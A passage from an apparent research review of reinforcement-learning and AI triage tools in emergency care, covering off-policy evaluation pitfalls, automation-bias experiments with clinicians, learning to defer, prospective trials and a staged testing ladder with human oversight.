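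Off-policy evaluation would not detect this loss. The second program takes each action exactly as often as the nurses did, so every record has a weight of 1 and the program's estimated death rate equals the nurses' rate, 3.7%. The program's true death rate is 4.9%. A large effective sample therefore doesn't show that a policy reproduces the clinicians' judgement.

The 2021 sepsis study acknowledges the same gap. Its model of the clinicians chooses treatments at random, in the proportions seen for patients in the same cluster. The researchers write that if real clinicians know more than the program, the clinicians will probably achieve better outcomes, even though the program's policy has the higher estimated value.

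### Why written cases avoid the problem

Written cases, such as those Babylon used, avoid the problem because the clinicians rating them see only the text, so a sign it omits, such as pallor, cannot influence the rating.

The software revealed findings to the Babylon agent at random, so the gaps in a partly seen case were unrelated to how sick the patient was. Gaps in hospital records are more informative. Caruana and colleagues found that pneumonia patients without a recorded test of blood urea, a sign of kidney function, had a lower predicted risk, probably because doctors seldom ordered the test for people who looked well.

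Researchers can also write two versions of a case that differ only in whether the patient is pale, and measure how much clinicians' ratings change. This would show how strongly pallor influences their decisions, at least for written cases, and give some basis for choosing Γ.

A program trained on cases that never mention pallor will overlook it in a real patient. The ratings it learned from were correct for the patients as described, but a patient in the waiting room may look much worse than their description suggests.

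## Experiments with clinicians: what a human check catches

A nurse at the triage desk can see that a patient is pale, even if the program's data don't include it. So an obvious safeguard is to have the program recommend a triage level and let the nurse overrule it. How much this helps depends on how often the nurse notices that the recommendation is wrong.

If a policy misses 100 of every 1,000 emergencies, staff who catch 60% of those misses reduce the number missed to 40, while staff who catch 20% reduce it to 80. Staff can also do harm by overruling the policy when it is right. Catching 60 misses is a net gain only if staff wrongly downgrade fewer than 60 (6.7%) of the 900 emergencies that the policy recognised.

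Much of the evidence on such rates comes from intensive care, where researchers have shown doctors recommended doses. Some of these doses came from the AI Clinician, the sepsis program trained on hospital records, and researchers invented others to resemble its advice.

### Doses from the AI Clinician

In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), Nagendran, Festor and colleagues asked 86 intensive-care doctors to prescribe fluid and a vasopressor for 16 patients shown on a computer. The doctors saw only the clinical data for some patients. For the rest, they also saw either what other doctors had given similar patients, the AI Clinician's dose, or that dose with an explanation. Different doctors saw the same patient under different conditions, so the researchers could compare their prescriptions.

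The AI Clinician's advice shifted doctors' fluid doses by an average of 90 ml an hour without an explanation and 85 ml an hour with one. The shift in vasopressor dose was the same with or without the explanation. Seeing other doctors' doses shifted the fluid dose by 70 ml an hour, which was not statistically significant.

The explanation listed the five measurements on which the patient was most typical of their cluster. It therefore explained why the patient was put in that cluster, but not why the dose suited it. Doctors who rated the explanations as more useful did not follow the advice more closely. Nobody knows the correct dose for these patients, so the experiment measures only how much the doctors were influenced, and a shift of 90 ml could have helped or harmed.

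In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and Levin (2023) watched 24 intensive-care clinicians use a sepsis program. The clinicians often followed one part of a recommendation and rejected or delayed another. Explanations generally made them more confident in the program.

### Deliberately unsafe doses

A later experiment tested whether doctors would reject dangerous advice. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) set up a simulated ward with a mannequin, a monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse, where 38 doctors each treated six patients. The researchers invented a recommendation for each patient and made two of the six unsafe. One was to sharply raise the vasopressor dose for a patient whose blood pressure was already high. The doctors then said whether they would stop the recommended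 dose if a machine were about to give it automatically.

The doctors would have stopped 83% of the unsafe doses and 29% of the safe ones. About 13 of the 76 unsafe doses would have gone ahead. The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, 92%, because it also counts doctors who did not stop the dose but asked for a senior opinion. Festor and colleagues reason that a senior doctor would most likely have rejected the dose.

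That is plausible, but the doctors often asked for help anyway. They did so for 40% of patients before they saw any advice, and for 57% after unsafe advice. They asked in about seven of the 13 cases where they let an unsafe dose through, which is close to the 57% rate. The requests are therefore weak evidence that these doctors had sensed a danger.

Even 83% is probably optimistic for triage. The unsafe doses were extreme, which Festor and colleagues acknowledge may have inflated the figure, and a patient wrongly rated level 3 instead of level 2 looks much less alarming than a massive overdose. The doctors also worked without time pressure.

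The 29% rate of stopping safe doses also matters. If only 1% of 10,000 recommendations were unsafe, staff would stop 83 unsafe doses and about 2,870 safe ones. Staff who learn that their objections are nearly always unnecessary may object less.

Colleagues can also weaken the check. Each doctor saw two unsafe cases, and in one of them the "nurse" tried up to three times to change the doctor's mind. Two of the 38 doctors, both junior, switched from stopping the unsafe dose to accepting it.

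Eye-tracking glasses gave usable data for half of the doctors. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) reports that their gaze settled on the program's screen an average of 962 times in unsafe cases and 704 times in safe ones. The screen also showed four explanations, including how far the recommended dose's Q-value exceeded those of the alternatives. The doctors looked at each explanation about 94 times in unsafe cases and 75 times in safe ones, but the study was too small to confirm this difference. They did not look significantly more at the chart, monitor or patient after unsafe advice, possibly because they could recognise the error from the dose alone.

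### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation while ignoring, or not looking for, information that contradicts it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review of 57 studies, found over-reliance or similar biases in ten of them. It also found that some clinicians dismissed alerts or distrusted the program too much.

In a 2023 study of acute respiratory failure by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, the AI's errors were more plausible than a massive overdose. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes how they gave written cases to 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who reached the right diagnosis about 73% of the time unaided. A reasonably accurate model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with an explanation. Models that the researchers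 had trained to be biased, for example to predict pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over, lowered accuracy by 11.3 points.

The explanation was a heatmap showing which areas of the chest X-ray influenced the model's prediction. When the model was biased, the heatmap could highlight something irrelevant, such as low bone density, but seeing it did not help clinicians regain the accuracy they had lost.

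Good predictions raise accuracy by 2.9 points and biased ones lower it by 11.3, so advice has no net effect on average accuracy when about one prediction in five is biased. But a biased model harms the same kind of patient every time, so patients over 80, for example, could receive worse diagnoses even while average accuracy rises.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan in which training did not prevent automation bias. All the doctors had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate a language model's output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult suggestions from GPT-4o. About 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician. Doctors who received unaltered suggestions scored 84.9% on average, while those who received suggestions with deliberate errors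 in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. Since only half of the second group's suggestions contained these errors, the errors probably lowered scores on the affected cases by more than the 11.6-point gap between the averages.

Experienced clinicians catch more wrong suggestions than inexperienced ones, but they still miss many. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

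A warning attached to each case may work better than general training. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors diagnosed six cases with a language model's advice, half of it wrong. Some also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each case, and they scored 7.6 points higher than the others. Three other language models produced the ratings, so the warning depends on those models detecting the error. In triage, three programs trained on the same hospital's records could all miss the same error.

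The form of the advice can also matter. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (2022), 438 clinicians and 516 other people chose between medical and police help for someone in a mental-health crisis. They were unbiased without advice. Biased recommendations led them to choose the police more often for African-American or Muslim men, but biased descriptive flags did not. A triage program could similarly point out that a patient takes insulin without suggesting a triage level.

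### How nurses respond

In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) asked 59 nurses and nine doctors to each accept or reject advice on 21 written primary-care cases. The researchers had made the advice wrong in 11 of the cases. Participants rejected 16% of the correct advice and accepted 50% of the wrong advice, even though on average they trusted the wrong advice less. They learned after each case whether the advice had been right, which triage nurses seldom find out so quickly.

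In the opening example, catching 50% of the misses would leave 5% of emergencies undetected. But if staff also downgraded 16% of the 900 emergencies that the policy had recognised, they would add nearly 150 misses, more than the policy made alone. Nurses would probably be more reluctant to downgrade an urgent patient than to reject a diagnosis in an online survey, so the real number could be far lower. Any test of human oversight needs to count both the misses that staff catch and the ones they add.

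Fotland (2026), in *Impact of a Prototype Combining Recommender Functionality With Structured Documentation*, tested a program with 22 Norwegian telephone triage nurses. It suggested questions and helped with documentation, but left the urgency rating to the nurse. The nurses took the same 15 simulated calls before they had the program and again five months later with it. Raters scored the calls' medical quality at 6.83 out of 10 before and 7.16 after. Triage accuracy did not change significantly, and the nurses became worse at finding out where the patient was.

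Even the small gain may overstate how much the program helped. The study had no control group, the nurses had seen the cases before, and the researchers had trained the program on those same 15 cases.

### When advice corrects the clinician

Clinicians make many mistakes unaided, so a program that is sometimes wrong can still improve their decisions. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. A program's prediction raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding an explanation did not significantly improve it further (88.5%).

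Advice has also helped under time pressure. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave 35 clinicians limited time to decide whether simulated trauma patients needed a blood transfusion or neurosurgery. A display that summarised the patient's data and then recommended a decision raised the odds of a correct decision by 80% compared with no support, even though a quarter of the recommendations were wrong.

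The recommendation appeared only after the case description ended, and by then the clinician had already answered and moved on in a third of the decisions. When a correct recommendation followed a wrong answer, clinicians corrected the answer in 15 of 66 instances. When a wrong recommendation followed a right answer, they switched to it in 2 of 31. Deciding first seems to protect clinicians from bad advice, but it also makes them reluctant to accept good advice.

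It is unclear why the display helped. Mastrianni and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between cases with right recommendations and cases with wrong ones. Several participants said that a recommendation they disagreed with made them stop and think, which could be useful whether or not the recommendation was correct.

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* found something similar among 228 critical-care physicians. They chose treatments for difficult sepsis cases, and five experts had rated every option beforehand. The program looked up similar past patients and recommended the treatment with the lowest death rate among them, rather than using Q-learning.

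Unaided physicians chose a top-rated treatment 47.1% of the time, compared with 56.3% for those who saw a recommendation, but the difference was not statistically significant. Always following the program would have led to a top-rated treatment only 31.8% of the time. Physicians moved towards the exact recommendation about as much when it was poor as when it was good. They did better overall because, when the advice was poor, many chose a treatment one step away from it, and these treatments were top-rated much more often than those further away.

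Less directive advice was no safer in this experiment. Physicians who saw two or three options to consider chose a top-rated treatment 47.9% of the time, and those who saw options to avoid chose one 42.9% of the time. The success of descriptive flags in the mental-health experiment therefore may not extend to other tasks.

### Three kinds of oversight at a triage desk

"Human oversight" can mean a check before the program's decision takes effect, a right to override it, or a review afterwards.

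If the check comes before action, a nurse has to confirm or change the level for every patient, which takes time. Triage usually lasts two to four minutes, whereas the doctors in the eye-tracking study spent 5.4 minutes on each simulated patient. With ten arrivals an hour, one extra minute per patient would take ten minutes of the nurse's hour. *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing* (2026) names task complexity, mental workload and the effort of checking as the main influences on over-reliance, and a crowded department increases all three. The nurse also needs information that the program lacks, which means seeing the patient and preferably forming an opinion before the recommendation appears. A nurse who needs a doctor's permission to change the level will often let it stand.

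When staff have a right to override the program, its triage level takes effect unless someone changes it. This takes almost no time until someone does, but nothing prompts staff to look again at a patient wrongly rated level 4, who waits among many rated correctly. Staff would have to keep checking the waiting room to find that patient.

They would also need to feel free to disagree. Some of Mastrianni and colleagues' participants feared that ignoring a recommendation could lose them their team's trust or have legal consequences, and a surgical trainee expected to be more afraid of contradicting the program in real time. Chinese emergency nurses interviewed for *Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications* (2026) had only a vague idea of their responsibilities when a program does the triage. A department could let nurses raise the program's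 urgency level on their own but require a second opinion to lower it. That would limit wrongful downgrades but increase overtriage.

A review afterwards comes too late to help the patient, but the reviewer has time and knows what happened next. Reviewers need outcomes for everyone, including people who went home or to another hospital, and the authority to change the program or switch it off. Reading charts at random is a poor way to find rare errors. If one in 200 low-rated patients was a missed emergency, a random sample of 100 of their charts would include no missed emergencies 61% of the time. Starting with patients who deteriorated is more efficient, though it misses anyone whose deterioration nobody recorded.

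### Learning to defer

Instead of having staff check everything, a hospital could have the program rate some patients itself and pass the rest to a nurse. *Learning to defer* means training the program to choose which patients to pass on. For a patient with record *x*, the rule is to defer if

$$L_h(x) + c < L_m(x)$$

Here *L<sub>m</sub>* is the expected harm if the program rates the patient, *L<sub>h</sub>* is the expected harm if the nurse does, and *c* is the penalty for using the nurse's time, in the same units. Suppose the program's expected harm is 12, the nurse's is 5 and the penalty is 2. Deferring totals 7, so the program passes the patient to the nurse. If the nurse is exhausted and the nurse's expected harm rises to 11, deferring totals 13 and the program should keep the patient. This rule differs from passing on every patient for whom the program's rating is uncertain, because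 the nurse may do even worse with them.

Suppose the policy that misses 100 of 1,000 emergencies defers a group of patients to nurses, and the group includes 100 emergencies, half of which the policy would have missed. The policy still misses 50 emergencies outside the group. If the nurses recognise 65 of the deferred emergencies, they miss 35, and the total falls to 85. If they recognise only 40, they miss 60, and the total rises to 110, which is worse than with no deferral. Recognising 65% is realistic for ordinary triage, since the Kaiser nurses recognised about the same share, but the deferred patients may be harder to triage than average.

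A program that is more accurate than nurses on average may still gain from deferring to them if they do better with some identifiable group of patients. epocrates, a medical reference service, summarises a 2025 study by Nover and colleagues in which triage nurses and a program both predicted hospital admission. The nurses identified 64.8% of the patients who were later admitted, and the program identified 70.8%. Combining the two was no better than using the program alone, so the nurses' predictions may have added little to the program's, at least for admission.

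Sepsis looks more promising for deferral. As estimated from old records, the sepsis program in *Indirect Influences* improved on clinicians' treatment overall, but its advantage disappeared when many organ systems were abnormal or the plausible treatments differed widely. A program can detect both conditions from the record and defer those patients to a physician. On the experiment's difficult cases, unaided physicians did better than the program would have done alone, but they did at least as well with its recommendation as without it. Deferring a patient without showing the physician the recommendation might therefore waste useful information.

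Deferral also requires the program to estimate its own errors reliably, and hidden confounding can bias that estimate. In the pallor example, the records make waiting look safer than the nurses' decisions, so the program would decide every case itself instead of deferring, and more patients would die than if the nurses had decided.

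## Prospective studies: what happened when triage tools met real patients

Most clinicians in these experiments treated mannequins or read case descriptions. With real patients, a correct recommendation helps only if staff act on it in time, and doing so may make another patient wait longer.

No published study appears to have used a policy learned by reinforcement learning to guide the triage of real patients. A web search in December 2026 for registered trials of such policies found only trials of tools that predict outcomes or apply fixed rules. I did not search ClinicalTrials.gov, the main American registry, directly, so the web search could have missed an unpublished trial.

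In the registered trials, staff receive a prediction and decide for themselves how to act on it. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Transforming ED Throughput With AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support System*, National Taiwan University has completed a trial with 4,016 patients in which AI models gave emergency staff diagnostic and prognostic information. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *A Study of Emergency Department AI Prediction Impact* describes a Mayo Clinic study comparing 141 days with AI scores displayed and 141 days without them. Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, randomised Swedish patients to test whether risk scores help dispatch nurses send the first available ambulance to the person most likely to deteriorate.

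Few AI systems in medicine have reached pilot deployment. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* counted only six pilot deployments, compared with 103 studies that relied mainly on benchmarks, 38 that used simulations and 30 that used old clinical data. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics*, a 2026 review, still lists prospective validation as something reinforcement learning needs before deployment. The closest evidence comes from reinforcement learning outside triage and from triage tools built with other methods.

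### Reinforcement learning at the bedside: insulin doses

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, used a learned policy to recommend insulin doses for 16 hospital patients in Shanghai. They built a model from the records of 12,981 inpatients to predict how a patient's blood glucose responds to a dose, and trained the policy on this model instead of on people. The policy received a reward between −1 and 1 for each glucose reading, with −1 for any dangerously low value. An extra training term pulled its doses towards those that doctors had given, so the method is partly imitation. Unlike Q-learning, which works through Q-values, the method adjusts the policy directly.

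The researchers tested the policy in stages before the trial. On 40 past patients, its doses differed from an expert panel's by 1.18 units on average, compared with 1.46 for junior doctors and 0.95 for senior ones. They repeated the comparison on records from a second hospital and then had specialists review, at the bedside, 40 of the policy's recommendations for current patients.

During the trial, doctors confirmed the doses twice a day and could reject any of them, but they adopted 90.2%. Staff measured glucose seven times a day and served standard meals. The trial excluded people who were pregnant, had diabetic emergencies or were due to have surgery.

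Average glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/l over up to five days, and no patient had a severe episode of low blood sugar. But the trial had no control group, and patients with poorly controlled diabetes usually improve once a specialist ward adjusts their insulin. When planning the trial, Wang and colleagues seem to have assumed that doctors' own adjustments would lower glucose by about 2.5 mmol/l, the same fall they observed. And because the trial had only 16 patients, the true rate of severe episodes could still be about one patient in six.

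A larger trial, *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (Ying, Fan and colleagues, 2025), randomised 149 patients at the same hospital and two others to insulin doses from an AI system or from senior specialists. The researchers do not describe the system as reinforcement learning. Patients spent 76.4% of the time in the target glucose range with the system and 73.6% with the specialists. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 2.7 points worse to 8.0 points better, so it excluded the six-point loss that the researchers had set in advance as the limit. Doctors accepted 752 of the system's 760 recommendations, so the trial hardly tested whether they would catch a bad one.

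Insulin dosing is a much easier problem than triage. Glucose responds within hours, staff measure it anyway, and they can correct a poor dose at the next meal. One patient's dose also doesn't reduce the care available to other patients. In triage, a patient whose urgency is underestimated may be harmed before anyone reassesses them.

### A computed policy for routing patients

A rule for deciding who needs a bed is the closest thing to an optimised policy directing real emergency patients. Many emergency patients can have their tests and treatment in a chair, and *Vertical Patient Streaming in Emergency Departments* (2026) determines which patients to send to a seated area and when. Healthcare Innovation's *Study* reports that the researchers used data from nearly 50,000 visits to the Mayo Clinic in Arizona to predict who would need a bed. They combined the predictions with a mathematical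 model of patient flow to find the most efficient routing, then simplified it into a decision tree that staff could follow without new software.

A 13-week trial with 11,015 patients came next. According to HealthDay's *Protocol IDs Patients Who Can Be Treated While Seated in the ED* (2026), the average stay was 11 minutes (4.2%) shorter than before the change.

This rule is a policy in the full sense, because it takes into account the state of the department as well as the patient. But the researchers derived it from an explicit model of patient flow instead of having a program learn it from rewards. Staff could also read the whole rule before using it, which they cannot do with a deep Q-network. The decision is less dangerous than triage, because it determines where a patient sits and not how long an emergency goes unnoticed. The trial compared two periods instead of randomising, so other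 changes at the hospital may account for some of the 11 minutes.

### Three departments that gave nurses AI advice

The largest study of AI advice in emergency triage covers 174,648 visits to three American emergency departments. Its main results appeared in *NEJM AI* in 2025. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (2026) followed with an economic analysis, and its corresponding author works for Danaher Diagnostics.

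The tool estimates three risks from what the nurse records on arrival, including age, vital signs, main complaint and known medical problems. The risks are critical care (death in hospital or admission to intensive care), emergency surgery within 12 hours of leaving the department, and hospital admission. If either of the first two exceeds a threshold, the tool recommends level 1 or 2. Otherwise the chance of hospital admission determines whether it recommends level 3, 4 or 5. The recommendation appears within seconds, with reasons in plain language, and the nurse makes the decision.

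Unlike a learned policy, the tool has no reward and does not estimate how a triage level affects a patient. People set the balance between undertriage and overtriage by choosing the thresholds. The tool also predicts outcomes under usual care, as the pneumonia models did when they predicted lower risk for patients with asthma.

The researchers compared the 180 days before each department adopted the tool with the 180 days after.

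| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | 83,404 | 91,244 |
| Rated level 1 or 2 | 27.3% | 24.9% |
| Rated level 3 | 48.8% | 39.7% |
| Rated level 4 or 5 | 23.9% | 35.4% |
| Critical-care patients rated level 1 or 2 | 78.8% | 83.1% |
| Median stay (minutes) | 311 | 292 |

Nurses recognised more of the critical-care patients without rating more people urgent overall. The share of these patients they rated level 3 or below fell from 21.2% to 16.9%. The researchers detected no change for patients who needed emergency surgery.

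These are the most encouraging figures for any triage tool used with real patients, but the study had no control group. It compared the 180 days before each department started using the tool with the 180 days after, so the two periods covered opposite halves of the year. Departments started using the tool between May 2021 and April 2023, while the pandemic was still changing who came to hospital. The training that came with the software might also have improved triage by itself.

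The mix of patients may have changed too. The second period had 7,840 more visits and 12,366 more low-urgency ratings than the first. If every additional visit had been minor, the low-urgency share would have risen to 30.4% with no change in how nurses rated patients. That would account for more than half of the observed increase, and the tool could account for the substantial remainder.

After adjustment for other factors, the follow-up analysis attributes about 16 minutes of the shorter stay to the tool, and it credits these gains with making room for 9.6% more patients. But if stays shorten by 5%, a department that is always full can take only about 5% more patients. Some of the increase probably had other causes, such as the return of people who had avoided hospitals during the pandemic.

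It would have been better to switch the advice on and off at random by day or by shift. Seasonal effects and most changes in who comes to the department would then have affected the periods with and without advice about equally.

### Accurate alerts that dispatchers ignored

Randomisation is possible even in emergencies. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) tested a program that analyses emergency calls in Copenhagen and calculates, second by second, the probability that the patient's heart has stopped. When the program detected a likely cardiac arrest, the trial randomised whether the dispatcher saw an alert. The program classifies calls rather than choosing actions, but the dispatcher's task is close to triage. A dispatcher who recognises the arrest can tell the caller how to start chest compressions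 while the ambulance is coming.

Over 169,049 calls, the program recognised 85.0% of the 1,110 confirmed arrests that ambulance staff had not witnessed, while dispatchers recognised 77.5%. But in the trial, dispatchers who saw the alert recognised 93.1% of arrests, compared with 90.5% for those who did not, a difference that could be due to chance. Both groups took about 1.7 minutes to recognise an arrest.

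Both percentages are high because the trial included only arrests that the program had detected, which were probably easier for people to recognize too. Blomberg and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a gain of ten percentage points, which was impossible with the control group already at 90.5%. The results are compatible with anything from a loss of about two points to a gain of about seven.

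These results measure how well the human check described in the previous section worked. Without alerts, dispatchers would have missed about 30 of the 318 arrests in the alert group. They still missed 22, even though a correct alert was on the screen in each of those calls. At best, the alerts prevented about a quarter of the expected misses.

Dispatchers had some reason to ignore the alerts, since 82% of those in the alert group were false. The centre had only about five alerts a day, so the dispatchers were not overwhelmed by them. Blomberg and colleagues think in hindsight that they should have trained the dispatchers more. They also point out that the same dispatchers handled calls with and without alerts, so they may have learned from the program what to listen for and done better in the control group too.

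### When advice changes what staff do

A trial in Maastricht found an even wider gap between a tool's accuracy and its effect. ReachMD's *MARS-ED Trial* (2026) reports on 1,303 emergency patients assessed by internal-medicine specialists. For about half of them, chosen at random, the doctor saw a score that uses blood tests, age and sex to estimate the risk of death within 31 days. If one patient who died and one who survived are picked at random, the score ranks the one who died as higher-risk 84% of the time, compared with 73% to 76% for doctors' own impressions.

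Access to the score changed the treatment plan of one patient out of 644. Forty-five patients died in each group. The trial was too small to draw firm conclusions about most clinical outcomes, but the score can hardly have affected them if it changed only one treatment plan.

The score differed from what the doctors expected for about half of patients: it was higher for 26.6% and lower for 24.6%. But the doctors saw it only after they had examined the patient and drafted a plan, and they could not work out what to do differently from a risk of death alone. For example, a patient may be likely to die within a month of an illness that doctors cannot treat any faster. The score also required at least four laboratory results, so it could not have helped a nurse at the front desk.

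*Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* describes a randomised trial in Thailand in which 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour of arrival when staff had a machine-learning alert, compared with about 60% under standard care. The alert changed how staff treated patients, but this is not yet proof that it improves survival.

The form of the advice may explain much of the contrast. A sepsis alert points to a specific drug that staff should give quickly. The insulin systems supplied a dose when a doctor had to prescribe one, and doctors adopted over 90% of those doses. The Maastricht doctors received a risk score after they had made their decision. A triage level is more like a dose than a risk score, because the nurse has to enter one anyway. Nurses would therefore probably follow a learned triage policy far more often than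 the Maastricht doctors followed their score, including when the policy is wrong.

### Silent trials

In a silent trial, a program runs on live patients while staff cannot see its output. The Copenhagen study contained something close to one, because the software hid the alert in half of the randomised calls but still recorded when it would have appeared. The program's live accuracy almost exactly matched its accuracy on old recordings, where it had detected 84.1% of arrests. The live run also showed that the servers were too small, which tests on old recordings could not have revealed. The program missed a quarter of all calls while the servers were down.

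By the standards of a silent trial, then, the program passed. It still made no clear difference once dispatchers could see the alerts.

The nearest example from emergency departments is Nover and colleagues' comparison of admission predictions. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI can boost triage efficiency in emergency departments, Mount Sinai finds* reports that the study ran for two months at seven hospitals, with more than 500 nurses and nearly 50,000 visits. The model had been trained on over a million earlier visits. A study this large makes it possible to check accuracy at each hospital, including for uncommon complaints.

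A silent trial is better suited to testing a prediction than a policy. Researchers eventually learn whether a patient was admitted, so they can check a prediction of admission. But if a policy's hidden recommendation was to wait and the nurse sent the patient straight in, they can't observe what would have happened if the patient had waited. They can count such disagreements and have experts review the charts, but they still need off-policy evaluation to estimate the outcome.

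### Language models and incomplete conversations

A triage tool's accuracy on finished records can also be a misleading guide to how well it works during a conversation. In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested six language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The models read conversations between a nurse and a patient but didn't advise anyone, and no real patients took part. The test is still relevant to chatbots that tell the public how urgently to seek care, because they also receive information about a patient a little at a time.

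The researchers scored agreement with the correct Emergency Severity Index level on a scale where 0 is chance, 1 is perfect, and larger errors count more. Given complete hospital records, the models scored between 0.59 and 0.70. In a further test on 50 simulated conversations, each model could choose when to commit to a level, and the best scored 0.295. Three experienced clinicians scored between 0.89 and 0.94 on the same conversations, so the conversations contained the necessary information.

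The models' ratings were mostly settled after the first four turns, in which the patient says what is wrong. Deleting later parts of the conversation barely changed them. When asked, the models could identify danger signs that came up later, but they did not use them to revise their ratings. Turning on extended reasoning did not generally help.

The clinicians scored nearly perfectly, but nurses in real departments choose the wrong triage level far more often, so the simulated patients must have been unusually clear. Newer models may also do better. But scoring well on completed records does not show that a triage program can handle a patient who mentions chest pain only at the end of the conversation.

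### Workload and who waits

Even a triage tool that works as intended can create extra work elsewhere. If Copenhagen's dispatchers had obeyed every alert, they would have recognised 54 more cardiac arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, or about 28 for each additional arrest. That would have increased such dispatches by only 2.7%, which many people would think worthwhile for a condition that kills within minutes. But when every ambulance is out, each false alarm delays help for someone else, and the trial did not measure what happened to those patients.

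The same kind of exchange took place in the waiting rooms of the three American departments. Nurses rated 22,769 patients level 1 or 2 before they had the tool and 22,721 afterwards. Unless fewer critically ill patients came in the second period, the critically ill patients whom nurses newly recognised took high ratings that other patients would have had. Better triage should have this effect, provided the patients who were rated lower could safely wait.

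Patients rated level 3, the middle of the triage scale, had the most to gain. They face extended waits, while the most urgent patients go straight in and the least urgent go to a fast-track area, according to an article by the tool's developers in ACEP Now (2023). With the tool, many patients moved from level 3 to the fast track. Typical stays became shorter, and so did long ones. Before the change, a quarter of patients stayed more than 554 minutes, and afterwards a quarter stayed more than 496.

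The risk is that more emergencies go unrecognised as the low-urgency group grows. The group grew from 19,934 to 32,300 patients, so if one in 200 had an unrecognised emergency in both periods, the number would have risen from about 100 to about 160. The better recognition of critical-care patients suggests that the rate fell. But critical care is only one kind of emergency, and no improvement was detected for surgical patients to offset the group's growth.

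The departments treated the additional 9.6% of patients without more staff or space, so the same staff had more patients to look after. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* counts this as a financial gain of $12.6 million if most of a department's costs are fixed, or $0.9 million if every visit costs the same. It also finds that where demand is not growing, the tool saves a hospital money by reducing overtime and contract labour. Hospital managers therefore decide whether the minutes saved at triage go to more patients, a smaller wage bill or shorter waits, regardless of what the triage program was trained to maximise.

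## What should be required before use: stages of testing, oversight and law

Zhao arranges the evidence a learned policy would need as a ladder with six rungs. Researchers first check whether the decision problem makes clinical sense (formulation), whether old records can support the comparison (identification) and how well the policy would probably do (estimation). They then look for conditions in which it fails (stress testing), try it in a working hospital (prospective study) and keep checking it after launch (lifecycle monitoring). Success on a higher rung does not make up for missing evidence on a lower one.

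Zhao sets no pass marks. The table applies the stages to a proposed policy that suggests an urgency level to the triage nurse, who decides. The stopping points are illustrative, and a hospital should set its own before it sees any results.

| Rung | What to measure | What would stop the project | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formulation | Whether the reward ranks pairs of cases as clinicians and patients do | Small changes to the reward change many patients' levels | Triage nurses, emergency doctors and patient representatives |
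| Identification | How often nurses gave similar patients the level the policy would suggest | Too few such records among patients whose level would change | A statistician independent of the developer |
| Estimation | Estimated harm under the policy, the nurses and a simple rule | No clear gain over the simple rule | The same statistician |
| Stress testing | Results by patient group, hospital, year and crowding | More missed emergencies in any group named beforehand | The hospital's patient-safety committee |
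| Prospective study | Missed emergencies, and waiting times for everyone | More misses than nurses make alone | An ethics committee to start, an independent monitoring board to stop |
| Lifecycle monitoring | Misses, overrides and data quality every month | Misses above a preset limit | A named clinician who can switch the system off |

### Tests on paper and on old records

Zhao warns that an action in a hospital record may be an order that nobody carried out. In triage, for example, a nurse might enter level 3 but walk the patient straight to a doctor. If that happens often, the program will learn that level 3 is safer than it is. Staff can check for this by comparing each patient's recorded level with the time the patient saw a doctor.

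The reward needs a similar check. Suppose researchers train the policy three times, penalizing a missed emergency 50, 100 and 200 times as heavily as an unnecessary level 2 rating, and the share of patients rated level 2 rises from 15% to 40%. Zhao would call this a specification problem. If the people choosing the balance between these errors cannot agree, Zhao recommends publishing the range of trade-offs instead of a single score.

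The identification stage would stop every triage policy if applied strictly, because the records leave out signs such as pallor. It is more practical to collect better data before going further. Nurses could record what they notice, and a hospital could also randomise borderline patients between triage levels 3 and 4 if experienced nurses disagree about them and an ethics committee accepts both options.

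To estimate a policy's performance, Zhao asks for at least two kinds of estimator, records not used to tune the policy, and comparisons with simple rules and other learning methods. One simple rule would be to flag patients who take insulin, as the Kaiser researchers suggested. If a deep Q-network does not perform better than nurses who have that flag, the hospital should use the flag instead.

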